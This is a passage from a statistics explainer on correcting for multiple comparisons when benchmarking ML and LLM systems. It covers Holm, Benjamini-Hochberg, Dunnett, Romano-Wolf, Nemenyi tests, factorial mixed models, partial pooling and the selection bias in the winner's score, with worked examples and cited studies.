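The original proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumed independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of positively related tests. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works for any dependence between tests, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. That sum is 2.28 for five tests and 6.3 for 300. With the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, three differences are significant in the first set of five p-values.

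### Which error rate to limit

The family-wise error rate suits a company that will act on a single result, such as replacing B with whichever rival passes the test, because one false positive could lead to the wrong decision. The false discovery rate is better for making a shortlist. If a researcher declares 100 differences among 300 pairs and about five are false, the list is still useful, especially if the researcher can check the important entries on new prompts.

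The false discovery rate applies to the whole list, so a few obvious differences can help doubtful ones pass. Suppose nine of the 24 rivals for M1 are so bad that their p-values against B are practically zero. If A's p-value of 0.02 is the next smallest, it ranks tenth, and its threshold is 0.05 × 10/24, or 0.0208. A therefore counts as different from B under Benjamini-Hochberg. Under Holm, A's threshold would be 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and A would fail. A company could thus get a promising result past Benjamini-Hochberg by adding terrible predictors to the grid, even though they provide no evidence about A.

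If no true differences exist, every declared difference is false, so the false share is 100% whenever any are declared. The false discovery rate then equals the family-wise error rate, and Benjamini-Hochberg limits both.

### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests depend on each other, so they are stricter than necessary when the tests are closely related, as the 24 comparisons with B are.

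Dunnett's test, from 1955, compares several treatments with one control. It measures each rival's lead over the baseline in standard errors and works out how large the biggest of the 24 leads would be, in either direction, if all 25 predictors were equally good. When the scores are equally noisy and equally correlated with each other, any two leads over B have a correlation of 0.5, and the biggest stays below 2.95 standard errors 95% of the time. Bonferroni would require 3.08. A's lead of 2.5 points is 2.33 standard errors, so it isn't significant under either method, but its corrected p-value is about 0.23 with Dunnett's test and 0.48 with Bonferroni. Dunnett's confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.7 to 5.7 points.

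In a real grid the correlations vary, so the Romano-Wolf method estimates the dependence from the data with a bootstrap. For the company's 24 comparisons it works like this:

1. For each rival, compute the average difference from B over the 1,000 prompts and divide it by its standard error. Call the result t.
2. Draw 1,000 prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for all 25 predictors.
3. For each rival, compute the average difference on the drawn prompts, subtract the average difference from step 1, and divide by the standard error on the drawn prompts. The subtraction removes any real difference, so what remains is luck.
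4. Write down the largest of the 24 results, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below is the critical value.
6. Declare a difference for every rival whose t, ignoring its sign, exceeds the critical value. Then remove those rivals, find the largest result among the remaining ones in each resample, and use the new, lower critical value. Stop when no further rival passes.

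Dividing by the standard error in steps 1 and 3 ("studentising") puts the comparisons on one scale, so that a rival with noisy differences doesn't dominate the maximum. Using the same prompts for every model preserves the correlations between their results. If 20 of the 24 rivals were near-copies of each other, the critical value would be about what it is for five rivals, while Bonferroni would still correct for 24. If the prompts come from templates, the company should draw whole templates in step 2.

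*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared corrections on synthetic and real evaluation data and recommends Romano-Wolf for comparisons with at least 30 items. Romano-Wolf did badly on small samples of very lopsided right-or-wrong scores, for example when nearly every answer is right. For fewer than 30 items, the paper recommends Shaffer's procedure, which refines Holm for comparing all pairs. If one of the 300 pairs among 25 predictors truly differs, at most 24 predictors can be equal, so at most 276 pairs have no difference. Shaffer's second threshold is therefore 0.05/276, compared with 0.05/299 for Holm.

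Correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix p-values that were wrong to begin with. *PerfArena* has each model solve the same problem in up to seven programming languages. On the ten compute-heavy programs, Rua and colleagues resampled whole problems and found that 21 of 78 pairs of models differed significantly in speed. The count rose to 33 when they treated each problem and language as a separate unit, because that analysis ignores the similarity between results for the same problem. *TabOmics* similarly notes that some of its 46 tasks are related, and uses the corrected p-values only as summaries of how consistent a difference is.

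### Ranks across many datasets

When the datasets are the sample, researchers often convert scores to ranks. The best method on each dataset gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. They then average each method's ranks across the datasets. Using ranks avoids combining metrics with different scales and keeps a single extreme score from dominating the average.

The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the usual formula, for K methods on N datasets with average ranks R₁ to R_K:

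χ² = 12N/(K(K + 1)) × (ΣR² − K(K + 1)²/4)

If all methods were equally good, every average rank would be near (K + 1)/2 and the statistic would be small. A significant result means only that at least one method differs from another. To find out which, many researchers use the Nemenyi test, which declares two methods different if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

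CD = q × √(K(K + 1)/(6N))

The expression under the square root is the variance of the difference between two methods' average ranks when every ordering is equally likely. The multiplier q accounts for testing all pairs and is about 3.16 for ten methods. With 20 datasets, the critical difference for ten methods is about 3.0 places.

A critical difference diagram places methods on a line by average rank and uses a bar to join those that don't differ significantly. *PoolBench* (2026) includes one comparing 19 ways of combining a language model's token-level activations into one vector, ranked on 11 concepts. The Nemenyi test found significant differences in 77 of the 171 pairs, but none among the best methods.

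The Nemenyi test has little power when there are many methods and few datasets. For the company's 25 recipes and four language models, the critical difference would be about 19 places, and the largest possible gap is 24. *TabNSM* (2026) reports a critical difference of 26.8 places for 37 models on five benchmarks, so it uses pairwise Wilcoxon tests against each of 38 baselines on nine benchmarks instead. All 38 differences are significant, with corrected p-values of 0.02 or less. Holm's correction could not have produced p-values this low, because the smallest one-sided p-value a Wilcoxon test can give on nine benchmarks is 1/512, or 0.002, and Holm would multiply the smallest of the 38 p-values by 38, which gives at least 0.07. The correction was presumably gentler, such as Benjamini-Hochberg.

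This floor on the p-value is easy to overlook when planning a study. *GraphNetz* (2026) compares four neural networks for graph data using ten training runs each, which gives six pairs of networks per dataset. If one network beats another in all ten runs, the two-sided Wilcoxon p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.00195. Multiplying by six gives 0.012, which is still significant at the 0.05 level. With seven runs, the corrected value could not go below 0.09. For the company's recipes, a Wilcoxon test across language models could stay significant after a correction for 24 comparisons only with at least ten language models, and after a correction for all 300 pairs only with at least 14, but the company has four.

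### How other methods can create a difference

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) object in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the result of the Nemenyi test for two methods depends on which other methods are in the study.

Suppose the company had 20 language models, and recipes A and B each beat the other on ten of them by similar margins. Any direct test of A against B gives a p-value of 1. Now the company adds eight near-copies of a third recipe that is always slightly worse than A. On the ten models where A beats B, the eight copies fall between them, so A has rank 1 and B has rank 10. On the ten where B beats A, B has rank 1, A has rank 2, and the copies rank below both.

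| | Ten models where A wins | Ten models where B wins | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Eight near-copies | 2 to 9 | 3 to 10 | 2.5 to 9.5 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

The gap between A and B is 4.0 places, and the critical difference is about 3.0. Under the Nemenyi test, A is therefore significantly better than B, although nothing about A or B has changed. Benavoli and colleagues point out that this can easily happen when researchers include several weaker variants of their new method.

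Including other methods in a study can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, one method beats another on about 86% of datasets, and the study also includes three far better methods. The two weaker methods always take the bottom two places, so their average ranks differ by at most 1. With 20 datasets and no correction, the test based on average ranks requires a gap of 0.98, so the better of the two has to win on all 20 datasets. The test detects the difference in 4.6% of simulations. A sign test, which only counts wins and losses between the two, detects it in 94%.

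They found the same instability with real classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, alongside two other classifiers chosen from five. The difference between the two versions was significant for seven of the ten possible choices. A Wilcoxon test on those two versions alone gives a p-value of 0.0002, whichever other classifiers are included.

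They recommend testing each pair directly, with a Wilcoxon or sign test, and then correcting for the number of pairs. Many researchers now do this. For example, *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) averages each training setup's scores over cross-validation splits and then over model families, so that each dataset counts once, and runs Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction.

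### The case against correcting

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, take the objection further and argue against corrections too. They propose the Multiple Comparison Matrix, a table with a cell for every pair of methods. Each cell contains the average difference in score, the number of datasets won, tied and lost, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. The matrix orders the methods by average score, so adding a method can't change the order of the others, as it can in a critical difference diagram. (Average scores have their own weakness, since they are hard to interpret when datasets use different metrics.)

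Their example compares five classifiers for time series, such as sensor readings, on 108 datasets. The classifier MultiROCKET beats H-InceptionTime by an average of 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, with 60 wins, 12 ties and 36 losses. The p-value is 0.015. Of the differences between the ten pairs of classifiers, eight are significant without correction, seven after Benjamini-Hochberg correction and six after Holm correction. MultiROCKET's lead over H-InceptionTime is one of the two that are no longer significant after Holm correction.

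Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show that whether Holm's correction finds a significant difference between two methods also depends on which other methods are compared. They took four classifiers and added every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. This produced four different patterns of significant differences among the original four, and the most common pattern appeared in only 1,876 of the 3,876 sets. So two studies with identical data on a pair of classifiers can reach opposite conclusions about it. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues add that a researcher who wants to claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best one only needs to include enough other methods. They also consider a full correction infeasible, because it would have to count every variant that researchers tried and dropped.

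Holm's correction does have this instability, but it is milder than in the Nemenyi test. Holm's corrected p-value is never smaller than the original, so adding methods can't make a difference significant if the uncorrected test finds none. In the example with eight near-copies, the p-value for A and B stays at 1. The number of tests also ought to matter to someone who scans the whole matrix for bold cells, because with 351 pairs of equal methods, about 18 would be bold by chance without correction. Someone who cared about only one pair from the start can use its uncorrected p-value. Adding methods to claim "no significant difference" misleads only readers who take a non-significant result as proof of equality.

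Reporting the uncorrected p-values with the number of tests serves both readers who want a correction and readers who don't. The matrix does this well, as long as nobody treats the bold cells as a list of established differences. Some Bayesian statisticians also reject corrections and prefer to pull the estimated differences towards each other.

### Simulations of the corrections

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, simulated search systems to find out which correction works best. They started from 129 real sets of results, each covering 50 topics, from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. For each set and topic, they fitted a curve for the probability that a document at a given position is relevant, then drew new result lists from the curves. They drew several times from the same curves to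 simulate systems that are truly equal, and changed the curves by a different amount for each system to simulate systems that all truly differ. They simulated 3, 5 or 10 systems on 10, 30 or 50 topics.

When the systems were equally good, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference far more often than the intended 5% of the time. Most corrections lowered this rate well below 5%, especially with t-tests. Wilcoxon tests using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction had a rate of almost exactly 5% with 50 topics.

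The randomised Tukey test was the only method that matched 5% throughout. It shuffles the scores among the systems within each topic, records the gap between the highest and lowest system averages, and repeats this many times. The p-value for a pair is the share of shuffles with a gap larger than the observed difference between the two systems.

Otero and colleagues measured "complete power", the probability that a test finds every difference, in cases where all systems truly differed. Wilcoxon tests did best, both uncorrected and with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The randomised Tukey test had almost no power with five or ten systems. They conclude that corrections generally do not reduce power, and recommend Wilcoxon with Benjamini-Hochberg.

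The design of the simulations favours that answer. Benjamini-Hochberg declares every difference in a family significant exactly when the largest p-value is below 5%, as uncorrected tests do, so the two have the same complete power by definition. When no systems differ, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, so Benjamini-Hochberg appears to control both. It declares more false differences than Holm in families that mix real and zero differences, but Otero and colleagues simulated no such families.

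They also tested the methods on real data, with 35 systems and 687 topics, and treated the averages over all topics as the truth. In smaller samples of topics, Wilcoxon with Benjamini-Hochberg again found more differences than any other corrected test. But by their criterion 590 of the 595 pairs truly differed, so a lenient method could hardly produce false positives in this experiment either. They cite an earlier simulation by Ihemelandu and Ekstrand that included a mixture of effect sizes and favoured the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli method.

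These results are good evidence that some correction is necessary and that Bonferroni-corrected t-tests are too conservative with about 50 items. They are weaker evidence for choosing Benjamini-Hochberg over Holm when falsely declaring a winner would have serious consequences.

### What researchers do

Few researchers correct for multiple comparisons. Yom-Tov's *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* samples 64 papers from the 2025 edition of SIGIR, a leading information retrieval conference. Of the 63 that compared some measure several times, 25 used significance tests, and only two of those corrected for the number of tests. Otero and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significant results in information retrieval are probably false positives.

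Some researchers leave the correction to the reader. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) compared 22 embedding models on tasks such as finding the earlier patents that a patent cites. They tested 15 pairs of models adjacent in the search ranking, using a paired bootstrap over 46,069 queries, and found nine significant differences. They report uncorrected p-values and suggest that readers apply a threshold of 0.0017, since the paper contains about 30 tests.

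All nine gaps pass this threshold as printed, with the largest p-value at 0.0013. However, each p-value is the share of resamples in which the lower-ranked model comes out ahead. This is a one-sided test whose direction was chosen from the scores themselves, so the p-values should be doubled. The largest then becomes 0.0026 and fails, leaving eight gaps that pass. One result in Yousefiramandi and Cooney's separate tests of fine-tuning, with a p-value of 0.0086, fails even without doubling. They also group models with no significant gap between neighbours into tiers, but warn that being in the same tier doesn't show that models are equal.

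Large benchmarks of methods for tabular data tend to be more careful. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 27 methods on 142 datasets, using a Friedman test followed by Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, and 260 of the 351 pairs remain significant. The 27 methods come from only 11 models, because eight of the models appear with default settings, with tuning, and with tuning plus an ensemble. Treating these versions as separate methods raises the number of pairs from 55 to 351, and some of those pairs compare two versions of the same model. Two models could not run on the largest datasets and received the scores of a default random forest there, so the tests that involve them partly reflect the random forest's performance.

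*TRL-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of turning tables into embeddings, uses the same tests. The next table shows its results alongside those from *Beyond IID* and *PerfArena*, whose pairwise tests use a bootstrap with Holm's correction.

| What researchers compared | Methods | Datasets or problems | Pairs still significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions from tables | 27 | 142 | 260 of 351 (74%) |
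| Speed of code for LeetCode exercises | 13 | 99 | 42 of 78 (54%) |
| Table embeddings, regression tasks | 13 | 46 | 38 of 78 (49%) |
| Table embeddings, another set of tasks | 8 | 13 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Speed of code for compute-heavy programs | 13 | 10 | 21 of 78 (27%) |

The true differences vary between these studies, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the studies with the most datasets find the most significant pairs, even though the largest one also has by far the most tests to correct for. In the study with 13 tasks, all four significant pairs involve the same weak model.

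## Separating the effects of embedding, classifier and language model

The company can avoid most of its 1,200 comparisons by comparing components instead of cells. Whether the paid embedding E2 is worth its price over the free E5 is a single question, and 20 pairs of cells help answer it, one for each combination of classifier and language model. This design is called a factorial experiment because every option of one factor, such as the embedding, occurs with every option of the others. Comparing the five embeddings with each other takes ten tests, as does comparing the five classifiers. The Bonferroni threshold for these 20 tests is 0.0025, compared with 0.000042 for 1,200.

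### Main effects and interactions

Suppose three of the embeddings and three of the classifiers gave these accuracies for M3:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 70 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| E2 | 72 | 74 | 73 | 73 |
| E3 | 71 | 73 | 78 | 74 |
| Average | 71 | 73 | 74 | 72.7 |

The main effect of a component is its average accuracy minus the overall average, which is 1.3 points for both E3 and C3. An additive model predicts a cell's accuracy by adding the two main effects to the overall average. For E3 with C3, that gives 72.7 + 1.3 + 1.3 = 75.3. The cell scored 78, and the 2.7-point difference is the interaction, the part of the score that depends on the particular combination.

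The 2.7 points understate how unusual the score for E3 with C3 is. E3 is exactly one point better than E1 with both C1 and C2, so based on the other eight cells, we would expect E3 to score 72 with C3. Its actual score is six points higher. This high score also raises the averages of its own row and column, so the additive model includes part of the surplus in their effects. In a three-by-three table, only four ninths of a surplus in one cell remains as that cell's interaction.

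The averages can mislead for the same reason. E3 has the best average, but E2 beats it with two of the three classifiers. A company that had to use C1 would choose the wrong embedding if it looked only at main effects.

The 78 stands out because it is the highest of nine scores, so its interaction needs a correction too. With 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.6 between cells, each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.89 points. The standard error of each interaction estimate is two thirds of that, or 0.59 points, because subtracting the averages removes some of the noise. If there were no true interaction, the largest of the nine estimates would still be around 0.9 points. The observed 2.7 points is 4.5 standard errors, and its p-value stays below 0.0001 after multiplying by nine, so the interaction remains significant. With only 250 prompts, the corrected p-value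 would be about 0.22.

The company can calculate the standard error from the marks on each prompt, without guessing the correlation. For each prompt, it takes four ninths of the mark for E3 with C3, subtracts two ninths of each of the four marks in the same row or column, and adds one ninth of each of the other four. These values average 2.7 points over the prompts, and their spread gives the standard error. This standard error only covers chance variation from the choice of prompts. To find out whether E3 and C3 work especially well together in general, the company can check whether the same cell stands out for M1, M2 and M4.

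Researchers often report factorial results as shares of variance. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) did this for the 63 main effects and interactions of six choices in a method that reads a language model's internal activations. In the M3 table, the embedding and the classifier each account for 32% of the variance and their interaction for 36%. The interaction comes entirely from E3 with C3 and would be zero if that cell had scored 72.

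With only one score for each combination of factors, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from noise. *DEPART* (2026) had one score for each combination of seven language models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, so it omitted the three-way interaction. The company can separate that interaction from noise because it has 1,000 marks for each combination.

Reusing the same items in every cell also breaks the independence that a standard analysis of variance assumes. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) reused tissue slides across settings, so it used analysis of variance only to rank design choices by importance. It then required effects to recur at full scale and on new models and data before drawing conclusions.

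### A model of every mark

A mixed-effects model estimates all the components together from the individual marks. For the company's grid it could be:

mark = overall average + embedding + classifier + embedding × classifier + language model + embedding × language model + classifier × language model + item + noise

The embedding and the classifier are fixed factors, so the statistical model estimates a value for each option. Items and language models are random factors, so the statistical model mainly estimates how much they vary.

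| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Embedding, classifier | The main effect of each option |
| Embedding × classifier | How far each pairing departs from the sum of its parts |
| Language model | How much accuracy varies from one language model to another |
| Embedding × language model, classifier × language model | How much a component's advantage changes from one language model to another |
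| Item | How much easier some prompts are than others, for a given language model |

The item term has the same effect as pairing. Williams shows that with only two predictors, the analysis reduces to a paired t-test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this to any number of language models.

Mandujano Reyes also shows that leaving out the item term makes a mixed model less precise. The study scored six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, and the best and worst were 5.3 points apart. The first mixed model had a random effect for the subject of a question but none for the question itself. Its standard error for a gap between two models was 1.57 points, close to that of an unpaired test. Adding the question effect lowered it to 1.30, and the paired test gave 1.28. The subject effect alone hardly helped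 because every model answered questions from every subject, so it cancels when models are compared.

Paired tests with Holm's correction found three significant pairs out of 15. Two of them were also significant in the full mixed model, but the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

Leaving out the item effect can also make results look too certain. Suppose the company wants the average accuracy of all 25 predictors for M3, which uses 25,000 marks. Treating the marks as independent gives a standard error of 0.28 points. If the predictors' scores have a correlation of 0.6, the true standard error is about 1.1 points, because averaging over predictors doesn't remove the variation they share.

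An item effect is not always enough either, because a prompt may suit E2 whichever classifier uses it. Suppose two predictors' scores have a correlation of 0.75 when they share an embedding and 0.5 when they don't. For one language model, a statistical model with only an item effect would then give the gap between two embeddings, averaged over five classifiers, a standard error of 0.6 points, when the correct figure is about 1.1. The statistical model needs an embedding × item term, similar to the terms in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) that let an item's difficulty depend on the language model and the wording of the prompt. It is simpler to average each embedding's marks over the five classifiers for each prompt and run a paired t-test on the averages.

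The embedding × language model term matters when the company wants to generalise to new language models. Suppose E2 leads E5 by 3, 2, −1 and 2 points on M1 to M4, an average of 1.5. If each lead has a standard error of 1.1 points from the prompts and the four are independent, the average is 2.7 standard errors from zero and p is about 0.006, which is evidence about these four language models only. A t-test on the four leads, which treats the language models as the units of replication, gives p of about 0.18.

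When answers are marked right or wrong, the size of an interaction depends on the scale on which effects are added. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) models the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, not the probability. On that scale, going from 50% to 60% is as large an improvement as going from 90% to 93.1%. An embedding that produces the first gain for a hard language model and the second for an easy one has an interaction in percentage points but practically none in log-odds. The choice of scale matters little in a table that runs from 70% to 78%, but it can matter across language models with very different accuracies.

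*Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a published example close to the company's problem, crosses embedding models with language models in a system that finds legal documents and answers questions from them. Its regression has a separate effect for each question and allows for correlated errors within a question. The embedding had a significant main effect on all three quality measures, but its interaction with the language model was detectable only for groundedness, which measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

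Failing to detect an interaction is weak evidence that the components' effects are additive. In a two-by-two grid, the main effect is the average of two gaps and the interaction is the difference between them. If the gaps are independent and equally noisy, the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many items.

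### Counting wins

Some researchers summarise a grid by counting how often each option came first. Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026), in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*, tested a system that answers questions about the methods of social science papers. An embedding finds the relevant passages in a paper, and a language model answers from them. They compared six embeddings across 78 combinations of 13 ways of splitting and retrieving text, two language models and three scores.

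The embedding bge came first in 34 of the 78 combinations, and the runner-up, SFR, in 17. If the combinations were independent and the embeddings equally good, each embedding would win about 13, and 34 wins would be practically impossible. But all the combinations used the same 140 papers, so an embedding that happened to suit some of these papers would benefit in many combinations. The same answers also count twice, because one of the three scores covers the full task and the other two cover its parts.

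Suppose the company compares E2 and E5 with 20 classifiers on the same prompts, and the two embeddings are equally good. If the 20 gaps were independent, one embedding would win at least 15 times in only 4% of such experiments. If the gaps had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, every number of wins from 0 to 20 would be equally likely, and one embedding would win at least 15 times in 57% of experiments.

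Win counts also don't reflect the size of each win. On the full task, bge beat its closest rival by 0.001 F1 in one combination and by 0.021 in another, and both count as one win. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong answers. In average F1, bge led by 0.009 on the full task and by 0.005 on each of the two parts.

Which embedding won most often also depended on the type of text. bge won 26 of the 42 combinations that retrieved passages of the original text. In the 36 where a language model first rewrote the paper as short statements, bge won only 8 and SFR won 14. A better analysis would average over the settings and then resample whole papers to get an interval for bge's lead. Rovera and colleagues used their results to choose one embedding for more expensive experiments, and for that purpose a wrong choice would matter little because the options performed so similarly.

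Wins across separate datasets are much better evidence. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) uses these wins to estimate a hidden ability for each algorithm, which determines how likely it is to beat another on a new dataset.

### Thirty-two systems built from shared parts

*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced Omni-StoryBench, which tests whether a system can continue a children's picture book. Given a page and a description of what should happen next, the system must produce the next illustration, the narration and a line of speech for a character. The benchmark has 900 items, and the total score is the average of three automatic measures and four scores from AI judges, on a scale of 0 to 10.

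Most of the 32 systems share parts. In 18 of them, an orchestrating model writes the narration and sends instructions to separate image and speech generators. Twelve of these use a large orchestrating model and form a complete factorial grid:

| Orchestrating model | FLUX.1-dev, Parler | FLUX.1-dev, VoxCPM2 | FLUX.1-Kontext, Parler | FLUX.1-Kontext, VoxCPM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.626 | 7.606 | 7.749 | 7.729 |
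| GPT-5.4 | 7.530 | 7.543 | 7.699 | 7.712 |
| GLM-4.6V | 7.436 | 7.457 | 7.631 | 7.655 |

FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext generate the images, and Parler and VoxCPM2 generate the speech.

Hyeon and colleagues resampled the 900 items 20,000 times, using the same items for all 32 systems in each round. Of the 496 pairs of systems, 476 had a 95% interval for the gap that excluded zero, and 462 remained significant after Holm's correction. Among the 31 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, only eight did.

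First place is one of the unresolved cases. Claude Opus 4.7 with FLUX.1-Kontext and Parler beat the same system with VoxCPM2 by 0.020 points, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.050. The two systems differ only in the speech generator, which barely affects the total score. Averaged over the grid, VoxCPM2 is 0.005 points better than Parler, but Parler is about 0.02 ahead with Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.01 to 0.02 behind with the other two orchestrating models.

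The image generator matters more. FLUX.1-Kontext is 0.16 points better than FLUX.1-dev on average in this grid, and it won all ten matched comparisons across the benchmark, by 0.12 to 0.28 points. The ten comparisons share the same items, so the size of the gaps is better evidence than the number of wins. FLUX.1-Kontext may do better because it receives the current illustration as well as a text description.

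The orchestrating model has the clearest effect. Hyeon and colleagues grouped the 12 systems with large orchestrating models before looking at the ranks, and all 240 comparisons with the other 20 systems favoured the large models after correction. Many of those 20 have an entirely different design, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the orchestrating model. Six systems use a small orchestrating model with about four billion parameters, which allows a fairer comparison. In the four setups matched on image and speech generators, the large models lead by 0.62 to 0.95 points, several times the effect of the image generator.

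The conclusions about components also depend less on how the seven scores are combined than the ranking of individual systems does. With the automatic measures alone, the system in 15th place moves to first. But across 18 ways of computing the total, the systems with orchestrating models always had the highest group average, and FLUX.1-Kontext always won its ten matched comparisons. The bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of items. Generating the pages again or using other judges would add more.

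### Partial pooling instead of correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a good enough model makes most corrections unnecessary. They recommend a multilevel model, which treats the true values being compared as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Each estimate then moves towards the overall average, which they call partial pooling:

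pooled estimate = overall average + w × (observed score − overall average)

w = σ_θ²/(σ_θ² + σ_y²)

σ_θ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_y is the noise in one score. The estimates all end up near the average if the true values barely differ (w near 0) and hardly move if the true values differ a lot (w near 1). Pooling shrinks the gap between two estimates more than it shrinks the gap's standard error, so the number of standard errors between them is multiplied by √w.

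The score of each of the 25 predictors for M1 includes noise specific to that predictor, with a standard deviation of about 0.92 points. An observed gap of three points between two of them is 2.3 standard errors before pooling. The next table shows how pooling changes this gap.

| Spread of true accuracies (σ_θ) | w | Gap after pooling | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.10 | 0.3 points | 0.7 |
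| 1 point | 0.54 | 1.6 points | 1.7 |
| 3 points | 0.91 | 2.7 points | 2.2 |

The company can estimate σ_θ² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the 25 observed scores. The formula does not include the number of comparisons.

Gelman and colleagues also doubt that two true values are ever exactly equal in social science, so instead of the error that corrections guard against, they worry about getting the sign of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. Their simulation uses the standard errors from a study of coaching for a college entrance test in eight schools. They drew true effects with a standard deviation of 5 points, small compared with the standard errors of 9 to 18, and compared all 28 pairs of schools in 1,000 simulations. With uncorrected tests, 47% of the simulations had at least one significant difference, and only 63% of the significant differences had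 the right sign. With the multilevel model, 5% of the simulations had at least one, and 89% of the significant differences had the right sign.

Pooling can also detect more differences than a correction does. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states, where true differences are large, the multilevel model supported more claims of a difference between states than a correction for the false discovery rate did.

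This is a strong argument, but the simulation favours pooling because its true effects came from the same kind of distribution that the model assumes. True effects in benchmark grids are often distributed differently. Suppose 24 of the company's predictors are equally good and one is truly four points better. The spread of true accuracies is then 0.8 points, w is about 0.43, and pooling shrinks the real four-point lead to about 1.7 points. A prior with heavier tails, which allows for an occasional outlier, would shrink it less.

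Now suppose 20 predictors are equally good and five are ten points worse. The spread is about four points and w is 0.95, so pooling barely changes the scores of the 20 good predictors, and the luckiest still appears to lead. Because the company included the five bad predictors, pooling would give it almost no protection against chance at the top of its table.

The problem in both cases is the assumption of exchangeability, that nothing known in advance distinguishes one true value from another. Gelman and colleagues themselves say that a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups should not be modelled as 120 exchangeable groups. The company's cells aren't exchangeable either, since E2 with C3 resembles E2 with C1 more than it resembles E5 with C4. Pulling each cell towards its additive prediction makes more sense, because pooling then shrinks only the interaction.

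The prior matters most when there are few groups. Four language models are too few to estimate well how much an embedding's advantage varies between language models, so the prior on that variation can largely determine the answer. Wainer warns that very narrow priors can affect the results more than the data do. Williams sees merit in a model that pools across algorithms but considers direct differences between pairs simpler.

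Researchers also sometimes cite the argument where it doesn't apply. *Generics in science communication* (2026) made no correction, on the grounds that its random effects for participants and conclusions already shrink noisy estimates. Those random effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but not the differences between fixed groups, such as laypeople and scientists. Similarly, the company's mixed model treats embeddings as fixed, so its ten comparisons between them still need Holm's correction. The company could instead model the embeddings as draws from a common distribution, but five embeddings are very few for estimating one.

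## Estimating how good the winner really is

Suppose A's 72.0% is the highest of the 25 scores for M1. Corrections for multiple comparisons make the test of whether A is better than B stricter, but they don't adjust the estimate of how often A will be right on new prompts. Dunnett's test, for example, raises the p-value of A's lead from 0.02 to 0.23 but leaves A's score at 72.0% and its lead at 2.5 points.

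The stricter the test, the more the observed leads that pass it overstate the true leads, on average. Suppose one rival truly leads B by 2 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 24 comparisons, its observed lead is significant only if it reaches 3.3 points, which happens in about 11% of samples. The observed lead in those samples averages 3.8 points, almost double the true one.

The usual confidence interval around the top score is also wrong. If the 25 predictors are equally good, a nominal 95% interval contains the winner's true accuracy only about 80% of the time when their scores have a correlation of 0.6, and 53% of the time when the scores are independent. More prompts don't help, because the bias and the width of the interval shrink at the same rate. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026), a study of scores that summarise patients' other illnesses, reports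 the same pattern. It also warns that the usual correction for overfitting assumes the winner was the only model fitted, so it leaves the inflation from selection in place.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines 12 runs of prompt optimisers (programs that write and revise instructions for a language model), each with an archive of 5 to 17 candidate prompts. Picking the best archived prompt on the test data makes it look better than the optimiser's final choice. The paper tests this advantage and estimates its size separately. No run showed a significant advantage after correction, and an estimate free of selection bias put the advantage at −0.001, with an interval whose upper limit was 0.011.

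### Scoring the winner on new items

The company can choose a predictor on one set of prompts and score it once on another. The second score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen predictor's accuracy, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. If future prompts will come from new templates, prompts that share a template have to go in the same set.

Only the winner needs a score on the second set, so this step takes very little computing. Most of the expense is in the prompts, because the company must pay for M1's answer to each one and then check it. Estimating an accuracy of 72% to within two percentage points takes about 1,900 new prompts.

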